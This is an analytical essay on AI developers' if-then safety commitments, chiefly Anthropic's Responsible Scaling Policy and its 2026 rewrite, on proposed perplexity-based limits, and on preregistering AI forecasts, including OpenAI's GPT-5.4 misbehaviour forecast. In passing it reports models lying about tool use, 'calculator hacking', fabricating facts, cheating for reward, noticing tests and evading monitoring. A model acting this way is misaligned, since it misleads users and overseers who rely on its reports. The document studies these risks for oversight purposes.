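Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments for AI, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer or regulator first chooses a "tripwire" capability. His main example is the ability to guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release a model with this capability only if determined users reliably fail to get that help from it, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the developer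 can't meet these conditions, it should not release or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the tripwire seems close.

People can accept such a commitment without agreeing on when a danger will arrive. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year expects to get safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it never will expects to have to do little more than test for it. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study of AI risk could both have signed a commitment like this, even though their forecasts hardly moved towards each other.

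It is hard to know when a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their success with that of people without the model. That would be dangerous and slow, so developers mostly give models easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well might be either close or far. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest the capability is near. A wider buffer leaves more time to prepare but produces more false alarms, as in flood relief.

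### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the GovAI blog, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and matched them to capabilities. The company would pause if a model was about to reach a capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a major rewrite, still described the original as a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

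The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund note that many people nevertheless believed the pause was a firm promise, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

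Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing staff to develop classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with weapons. In May 2025 the company switched on the third level of safeguards for relevant models as a precaution, when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. This is the best evidence that an AI developer can keep an if-then commitment, although the safeguards were within the company's means and it did not have to pause.

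Anthropic also amended the policy. In its public change log, Anthropic (2026) listed several lapses from the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version lengthened the interval to six months because Anthropic thought, reasonably, that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it switched on the third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the amendment excluded sophisticated insiders in general as well. Outsiders can see from the log that the requirement became easier just as it took effect, but they can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the stricter one.

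### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced the central promise.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Much stronger future safeguards | Anthropic's own commitment, with an exception | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| First threshold for AI that automates AI research | Able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Able to compress two years of AI progress into one |
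| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Overall Risk Reports every three to six months, and a published list of safety goals |

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. The results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but American politics had shifted towards competitiveness. Finally, one company might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place alone.

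Its broadest argument was that if Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on leading models. This resembles the flood plain example, because a promise to pause looks best before the time comes to keep it. The argument also depends on a counterfactual that is convenient for the company. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same reasoning to keep going.

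Williams and Freund object that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was serious, and a report in which it admits a high risk while defending the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic still largely grades itself. If the problem is collective action, they add, the company should press harder for regulation.

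They came to view the change more favourably after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards. A eurozone government over the deficit limit has a similar incentive to forecast an improvement. Removing the penalty may therefore make the company's risk assessments more honest, although they now have less effect on what it must do.

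The timing of Anthropic's decision to remove its entry-level researcher threshold deserves more suspicion than it has received. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and too subjective. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the much higher one. Anthropic was open about the difficulty and voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But the change was like amending a registered measure after most of the evidence is in, and readers should give it less credit than a change made a year earlier.

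### The policy's current text

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, as current on 2 December. In the policy, the company separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the industry, and states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix adds commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Since version 3.1, the company has also made clear that it is free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not commit it to pausing.

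The threshold for automated research can now be met in two ways. Anthropic's models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company might observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. Twice the normal rate means two years of normal progress in one year. For instance, if models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, the threshold is an 81-fold increase in one year.

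These definitions are more precise than the earlier wording, but the second depends on knowing how fast AI would have improved without help from AI. Nobody can observe that directly, and the people best placed to estimate it work for the company. If Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the threshold, its own plan calls for ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and a Risk Report that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but Anthropic doesn't promise to stop if it can't make that argument itself.

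A company may slow down even without a rule requiring it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosing that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, after deciding that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and wrote that no incident had prompted it.

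The delay counts against the view that a company can never wait alone. But Anthropic chose the standard, how long to delay and when to announce it, so nobody outside the company could have required the delay or can require another.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed thresholds that several companies would share. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's own figures. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for agreed limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as safety methods improved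 and people's own abilities grew. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's post does not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Its loss is its average logarithmic score, which is also used to grade forecasts, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct word a 25 per cent chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

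Loss reflects many abilities in a single number, doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as an ordinary benchmark, and is available before the later and possibly riskier stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. His figures are given in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

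His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The table compares four older OpenAI models, using OpenAI's measure of loss and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss, even though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

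Kaplan also thinks that loss is easy to game. A developer usually wants its model to look strong on benchmarks, but under a limit it would want the model to look weak. It could change the final phase of pretraining or use a different training objective to make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to make a worse product or lie about the results. That argument is much weaker for a model the company keeps to itself, because outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests.

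Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of gaming. A company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any word containing Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but might struggle to tell whether a less obvious change was cheating or ordinary research. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as long as a reasonable third party acts as judge. A number is harder to dispute than a company's written case that its model is safe, and the companies could correct the standard as they found loopholes.

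Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to use heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could make those models more likely to cheat to get high scores. In Anthropic's automated checks of four recent Claude models, the smallest had the worst score for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest had the best (2.67). This evidence is thin, because it covers only four models and Kaplan concedes that the largest was also the most aware that it might be in a test. Stronger pretraining is also risky, because it lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

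These objections apply to a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki wanted other measurements too, and according to Larsen and colleagues, he had already named progress outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan would likewise keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. His choice of index does not seem self-serving, since Anthropic's best released model scores 179.4 on it against 176.4 for OpenAI's, though the two companies' models were not tested under the same settings. The harder disagreement is about how to combine the measures. False alarms will be common if developers must stop when any one measure passes its limit, but if they must stop only when every measure does, a company can avoid stopping by gaming just one.

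### Binding oneself while still learning

A developer needs to be able to change its thresholds, or it would still be using rules written for the chatbots of 2023. But if it can change them at any time, its commitments are only statements of its current intentions. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several of the changes were small clarifications, and one made the policy stricter by giving an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to approve outside reviewers.

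Kydland and Prescott suggested letting new rules take effect only after a delay, perhaps of two years, except in emergencies, so that no one could escape a rule today by rewriting it. Two years is probably too long for AI, but a developer could adopt stricter rules at once and delay looser ones by six months. With that delay, the entry-level researcher threshold would have applied to Anthropic's models until late August 2026. If that threshold was badly chosen, the company would have wasted effort on it for six months, perhaps while rivals caught up. The delay is worthwhile only if companies are tempted to drop good rules more often than they are stuck with bad ones.

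Outside enforcement can reduce the temptation while still allowing revision. An outsider can take the measurement, as the laboratory did for the smokers, and decide whether a proposed change is a correction or a way to avoid the commitment. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outside auditors with access much like an employee's, who could test unreleased models. This would deal with much of the problem of companies grading themselves, though an evaluator who can only report has less power than one who can stop a training run.

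A rule that binds every leading developer also weakens the argument that pausing alone hands the lead to someone worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include mandatory testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The penalties would have to be credible. Many trial results still go unreported despite the threat of fines, and the eurozone's ministers declined to punish one another. But Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep discovering better training methods that a limit bars them from using, capabilities could jump as soon as someone lifts or breaks the limit.

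Laws can go out of date as well. California and New York both use 10²⁶ computing operations in training as a threshold for their rules on the most advanced models. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than that because training methods had become much more efficient. Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. Legislators could fix the duties and penalties in the statute and have a regulator review the threshold every six months. The review dates would be set in advance so that no company could time a request for a change to suit its next model.

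## Whether the case for registering trials extends to AI forecasts

The case for registering AI forecasts borrows much of its authority from medicine and psychology. It rests on four premises:

1. A claim that someone fixed before the evidence arrived deserves more trust than one made to fit the evidence.
2. Registration gets scientists to fix their claims beforehand.
3. Researchers can identify the features that make registration work.
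4. A record of AI forecasts can have the same features.

If any of these is badly wrong, the experience of medicine and psychology gives little reason to trust a registered AI forecast more than an unregistered one.

### Whether it matters which came first

Philosophers say that a theory predicts the evidence it fits if its author built it without using that evidence, and accommodates the evidence if the author did use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over which gives a theory more support back to the 1840s. William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people overrate it because anyone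 who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that reason provides the extra support.

Bayes' rule seems to support Keynes. In the accounting example, the forecaster updated her belief using only her prior confidence and the chances of a pass if her claim was true and if it was false. The calculation does not include when she thought of the claim. Accommodated evidence can also be very strong. In an example by Colin Howson, someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the urn contains about the same share of black tickets as the sample. Similarly, if an AI system solves 700 of 1,000 tasks chosen at random from a large set, this strongly supports the claim that it can solve about 70 per cent of the set, even though the tester took the claim from the results.

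The best reason to care whether a claim came before or after the evidence is that the timing helps readers judge the person making it. Patrick Maher imagined two people who each write down the results of 100 coin tosses. One writes the whole list before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The other waits for 99 tosses, copies them down and guesses the last. Their lists are identical, but most of us would trust only the first person about the final toss, because 99 correct predictions are overwhelming evidence of a reliable method.

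The same reasoning works with smaller numbers. Suppose a reader believes that one AI forecaster in 100 has a method that is always right, and that the others answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. A guesser would get eight questions right only once in 256 attempts. So if a forecaster answers eight correctly in advance, the chance that she has the method rises from 1 to 72 per cent, and the chance that her next answer will be right rises to 86 per cent. If she had only explained the eight outcomes afterwards, she would have provided no evidence of a method, and the chance that her next answer will be right would stay at about 50 per cent.

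This calculation assumes that the reader did not pick the forecaster because of her success. On average, one in 256 guessers will get all eight questions right. Choi therefore warns in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that we can badly misjudge a method if we see only its successes.

Whether a theory came before or after the data can also show how freely someone fitted it. A curve with many adjustable parameters can follow every bump in past benchmark scores, including bumps due to luck, and then predict badly. The philosophers Hitchcock and Sober analyse this problem, called overfitting, with a formula by Hirotugu Akaike. It takes the logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting version gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line has two parameters and a log probability of −20, while a wavy curve has six and a log probability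 of −17. The curve fits better, but the line scores −22 and the curve −23, so the line should predict new data slightly better. Readers who can see both models can calculate these scores without knowing when anyone proposed the models. If they can't see the models, they can treat a successful prediction as a sign that the author did not overfit.

Weak predictivism is the philosophical view that prediction has no special power of its own but is a sign of other good qualities. This is enough to justify registration, and it suggests that registration is most useful when readers can't check those qualities directly. Readers can verify a mathematical proof without knowing whether anyone predicted it, but many AI forecasts rest on personal judgement or private models, so a forecaster's record may be the best evidence outsiders have.

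### Severe tests and weak theories

In *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, Lakens (2019) bases his case for registration on the severity of a test, its capacity to show that a false claim is false. In his view, researchers write down their plans so that other people can judge how severe the test was. He argues that preregistration does not in itself make a study better, since researchers with perfect memories could prevent bias by making a mental note of their plans.

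A preregistration plan should state which results would count against the prediction, as well as how the researchers will analyse the data. Narrow predictions also make the test more severe. Lakens compares a darts player who predicts a bullseye and hits it with one who predicts only that the dart will hit the board. A forecast that the best AI system will score between 20 and 90 per cent on an exam is much like the second player's prediction, however carefully the forecaster registers it.

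Mayo, the philosopher who developed the idea of severity, doesn't think it always requires a prediction. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) gives the example of police who search a whole database for a match to a criminal's DNA. They use the DNA to choose their suspect, but the match is still strong evidence if false matches are rare enough. With a million profiles and a false-match rate of one in a trillion, the chance of any false match is about one in a million. If the rate were one in a million, the search would produce about one false match on average. Searching dozens of noisy benchmarks for one on which AI beats people is closer to the second case.

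Mayo also points out a tension between preregistration and some kinds of Bayesian statistics. Suppose a researcher keeps adding participants until her result looks convincing. On these Bayesian accounts, her data support the same conclusions as if she had planned that number from the start. Mayo objects that adding participants this way is more likely to lead to a false conclusion. Forecasters can largely avoid this dispute, because both sides can score a dated probability against the outcome. Both sides also have reason to object if a forecaster publishes only her best results, since readers then see a misleading sample.

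A more damaging objection is that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and their co-authors argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the underlying theory. If that link is weak, better statistics do little to improve the theory, and they see little reason to expect preregistration to help researchers think of a better one. Donkin and Szollosi add in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that existing data can rigorously test an explanation proposed afterwards, provided it has implications beyond the facts it was meant to explain. They would judge an argument by its quality, regardless of when someone thought of it.

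They are right about weak links, and AI forecasting has many of them. Someone can register a benchmark forecast with perfect rules and still learn very little about accountancy if nobody knows how the benchmark relates to accountants' work. In the accounting example, the forecaster had to state that relationship as two probabilities, which let others criticize her assumption but didn't make it correct.

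The case for ignoring whether a theory came before its evidence is less persuasive for AI. It relies on experts being able to tell good arguments from bad ones, and AI forecasters have disagreed for years after hearing each other's arguments. Anyone who proposes a theory of AI progress today also already knows most of the public data, so few existing facts can test the theory independently. New outcomes provide a fairer test, as long as the theory's author has committed to a prediction about them in advance.

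### How far registration works in science

The evidence that registration gets scientists to commit to their claims beforehand is mixed. Investigators often register trials late or change the main outcome, and preregistered psychology studies report about as many positive results as others do. Choi cites an estimate that close to half of the preregistrations on the Open Science Framework, a large public repository, remain unpublished. Researchers may also fail to notice that they are making a choice. Maziarz describes a Dutch study in which observers watched medical researchers run a registered trial. The researchers made some decisions without considering any alternative, so they could not have registered them. The title of one defence, *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, sums up the position of the more careful supporters, who claim that preregistration reduces unnoticed flexibility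 but admit that planning ahead takes practice.

The evidence for registered reports is better, since they contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. Choi repeats an argument by Scheel and colleagues that selection and flexible analysis must explain part of the difference. Without them, psychologists could report success in 96 per cent of ordinary papers only if more than nine in ten of their hypotheses were true and their studies detected more than nine in ten of the real effects, and neither is plausible.

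The comparisons do not separate the effects of a registered report's detailed plan, outside review and guaranteed publication, so it is harder to say which of these features reduce bias. Economics trials with an analysis plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking than those with only a registration, but that evidence is weak. AI forecasters will be tempted to copy the easiest feature, a dated public page. On the existing evidence, that page is useful mainly for showing which forecasts people made, and review and guaranteed publication probably do more to prevent bias.

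### How AI forecasts differ from trials

A drug trial may have hundreds of patients, each providing a separate observation, but a forecast about AI in 2027 can be tested only against what happens that year. Suppose Ann gives a 60 per cent chance to each event in a series and Bea gives 40 per cent. Each event that happens favours Ann by only 1.5 to 1. Even if Ann's probabilities are exactly right, she would need about 37 independent questions, on average, for the evidence to favour her by 20 to 1. Questions about AI are rarely independent, so she would probably need many more.

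A forecaster who is accurate on one subject may not be accurate on another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before AI 2027. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, expecting a much larger surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided between ideological groups. AI 2027 likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but several still compete. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so skill at extending technical trends will be less useful. A registry should therefore report accuracy separately for each subject.

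Nardo also thinks forecasts are becoming less precise, because Kokotajlo's first scenario described one future and his later work gives wide ranges of dates. This is not necessarily a decline, since a wide range may be an honest statement of uncertainty and can be graded with a proper scoring rule.

AI forecasting also has no gatekeeper. A medical journal can refuse an unregistered trial, but anyone can publish a forecast on a blog. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) say in *Reproducibility* that research venues do not require preregistration even for AI experiments. Those who pay for forecasts or rely on them are probably best placed to insist on preregistration. A government department could refuse to use forecasts from anyone who does not publish a complete record, although it would lose some good advice at first.

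Forecasts can also change their own outcomes. A prediction that AI will soon write most software may attract the investment that makes it come true. A warning about a dangerous capability may lead a developer to remove it, which will make the forecast look wrong. The forecaster can state one probability assuming nobody acts on the warning and another that allows for people's reactions, but if people do act, only the second can be scored.

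This problem is worse when the forecaster controls the outcome. A developer that has publicly predicted a high benchmark score can spend more on reaching it, or choose a favourable way to run the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage here, because people are less likely to have manipulated data they accommodated than data they predicted. In AI, the companies with the best information for making forecasts often hold the only data that can show whether those forecasts were right.

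Finally, AI changes faster than most reviewers work. OpenAI began deploying GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1. A journal that took three months to review a plan for forecasting a model's results might approve it after the model had been replaced. Reviewers are also burdened by the number of papers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that annual publications in information and computer science grew by 72 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26 per cent in biomedical and clinical research. Reviewers could save time by approving a method once and letting forecasters reuse it for each new model, with only the numbers changed.

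### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4

The closest existing equivalent of a registered trial is an OpenAI study that forecast how often its GPT-5.4 Thinking model would misbehave in ChatGPT, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another OpenAI model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of replies with each problem as their forecast of how often that problem would occur after release.

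The team registered its forecasts on the Open Science Framework on 6 March 2026, together with three hypotheses:

- The simulation would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2.
- It would be more accurate than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, a collection of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. This comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content.
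- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003 per cent of replies or more.

The team tested the first two hypotheses with a version of the logarithmic score. If a behaviour appeared in *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the score was −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower was better. The team averaged the difference between the simulation's score and the baseline's across all behaviours. The measurement would cover days 7 to 21 after release.

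After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, leaving the hypotheses, categories, measurement period and scoring rule unchanged. The researchers say they did not look at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates less accurate. The other was a typo that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the no-change baseline look worse than it was.

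The table gives the *p*-values at each stage. A small value is evidence that the simulation beat the baseline.

| Version | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on average. The published rates show that the typing error accounts for the whole difference between the April result and the corrected one. Registration did not prevent this mistake, but it lets readers see the result with and without the error.

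The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts on six of the nine kinds of content. Williams and colleagues rightly decline to call this result confirmatory, since they had corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. They also predicted that they would find no new kind of misbehaviour, and they found none. To conclude that there was none, they have to assume that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for this assumption is that a similar audit, run in retrospect, would have caught one fairly common behaviour in GPT-5.1 before its release.

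That behaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking, also produced the largest error. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times that. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been off by a factor of only about three. The researchers attribute the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. When they had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the simulation, most of those errors remained, which supports their explanation. But they reached it after seeing the errors, so a better test would be whether a repaired simulation accurately predicts a later model's rates.

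The registered scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, although Williams and colleagues write that they care most about forecasts that are wrong by a large factor. The forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of about 3.5, but this hardly affected the average because such content was rare. Fabricated facts affected the average so much that leaving them out would have put the simulation ahead. This mismatch is a good reason to reconsider the weights before the next forecast, but not to change them for this one.

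The simulation also beat the no-change baseline on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. It may well be most useful when behaviour changes a lot. But this was not a registered hypothesis, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

| Feature of a good trial | What the GPT-5.4 forecast had |
|---|---|
| Public plan before the results | Yes, though the team revised the forecasts after release |
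| Outcomes and scoring rule fixed in advance | Yes |
| Something to compare with | Yes, two baselines |
| Many observations | About 700,000 conversations, but only one release |
| Researchers unaware of the results | Yes, by their own account |
| Outside review of the plan | None reported |
| Independent measurement | No, OpenAI supplied the data and the model that graded them |
| Publication of disappointing results | Yes, though no journal had promised it in advance |

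The forecast therefore had most of the features that researchers can provide themselves but few of those that need an outsider. The measurement period ended on 26 March, and the team says it looked at the data nearly four weeks later. OpenAI held the data in the meantime. There is no sign that anyone looked early, but an independent body could have kept the results until the final forecasts were in. It could also have recorded when the model was released. The measurement dates imply that OpenAI released it on 5 March, a day before the registration date, although the researchers write that they registered first. Time zones may explain the difference.

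The revised forecasts also came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4, and the forecasts available then beat neither baseline by a significant margin. Researchers running a drug trial can improve their methods before anyone looks at the data, but a safety forecast has to be good enough when the company decides whether to release the model.

Outsiders could make similar forecasts, but they couldn't check them, because the actual rates came from OpenAI's private records. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were fairly good for old public data. For three GPT-5 models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

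### Proposals to preregister AI experiments

Other researchers want to preregister experiments on AI systems, where choices about the test can greatly change the result. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) proposed registering twice, once before training a model and again before testing it. They describe a study of how often people share posts on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right almost every time, mainly because few posts were shared that often. With the same data, a model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35 per cent of the variation.

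*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom researchers have in experiments that treat AI systems like human participants. It examines anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull someone's estimate towards it, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher could publish almost any conclusion by choosing the right combination. Researchers using Vaccaro's template report the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for excluding answers, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

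Maziarz argues that researchers can p-hack before they register, by choosing a design that is likely to give a novel result, which he calls "pre-hacking". Trying many designs is expensive with human participants. With AI agents, each trial takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher could run all 2,430 combinations in private and register the best one. Requiring researchers to disclose such runs helps only if they are honest. Registering the experiment for a model that has not yet come out would be safer, since nobody outside the developer could try the model in advance.

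Vaccaro is also too confident in writing that preregistered psychology studies tend to report more null results. One of the three studies cited for this claim, by van den Akker and colleagues, found no such difference.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams go further and favour a preregistration mandate for AI research, so that policymakers have more reliable evidence. As a warning, they cite a 2010 economics paper on public debt and growth that governments used to justify spending cuts and that was later found to contain calculation errors. Preregistration would not have caught those errors. Other economists found them by redoing the calculations, so the example better supports sharing data. A mandate also would not fix the weak theories that worry Donkin and Szollosi. It would be most useful for experiments that test a specific claim a regulator intends to rely on, and least useful for early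 work in which researchers are still working out what to ask.

### A complete registry entry

The entry below returns to the forecaster and her professional exam. The institutes and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and list | 15 January 2027, forecast 4 of the 12 she will make this year |
| Claim | At least one AI system will pass the Northern Institute of Accountants' final written exam in November 2027 |
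| Probability | 20 per cent |
| Range | 80 per cent sure that the best AI score will be between 42 and 66 per cent |
| Baseline for comparison | 5 per cent, from a simple rule that assumes little change |
| Latest evidence | The best AI score on the 2026 exam was 48 per cent |
| Systems | The top three released models on a named public ranking on 1 November |
| Conditions | One attempt each on the day of the exam, with no web access or human help |
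| Who decides | A university laboratory runs the test, and two examiners mark the answers without knowing which ones came from AI |
| Pass mark and deadline | 60 per cent, with results by 15 December |
| Scoring rule | Brier score |
| Larger claim | Within five years, AI will be able to do most of a junior accountant's work: 25 per cent now, 62.5 per cent after a pass, 16 per cent otherwise |
| Promised action | If a system passes, an accountancy firm will stop recruiting trainees until it has reviewed their training |
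| Fallback | If the institute announces before the exam that it is dropping it, the Southern Institute's exam and pass mark will count |
| Forecast for the fallback | 30 per cent chance of a pass; the larger claim then moves to 50 per cent after a pass and 14 per cent otherwise |
| Voiding | Only if neither exam takes place |
| Amendments | Dated and public, with the latest AI score; both versions will be graded |
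| Interests | She advises the accountancy firm and owns no shares in AI companies |

Suppose the best system scores 63 per cent in November. The claim has come true, the result falls within her range, and her Brier score is 0.64, compared with 0.90 for the baseline. She raises her confidence in the larger claim to 62.5 per cent, and the firm stops recruiting trainees. If she thinks this year's exam was unusually easy, she can add a note and a rule about difficulty to next year's entry, but she can't discount this year's pass on those grounds because she registered no such condition.

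If the best system scores 59 per cent, no system has passed, and she can't count the near miss as a pass. Her Brier score of 0.04 is worse than the 0.0025 scored by the baseline, a simple rule, but her predicted range gets credit for including 59. Her confidence in the larger claim falls to 16 per cent, and the firm carries on recruiting. Because a few marks on one exam would decide whether she or the baseline looked better, readers should compare them over all 12 forecasts, preferably over several years.

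Suppose that in June the Northern Institute announces that coursework will replace its exam. The announcement triggers the fallback, so the laboratory tests the same number of systems, chosen in the same way, on the Southern Institute's exam. None passes. The forecaster's score is 0.09, based on the 30 per cent she gave for that exam, and her confidence in the larger claim falls to 14 per cent. The registry still displays her original 20 per cent, marked "exam withdrawn by the institute, June 2027", with a link to the announcement. If the Northern Institute had dropped its exam in December, after the systems had taken it in November, the November result would have counted.
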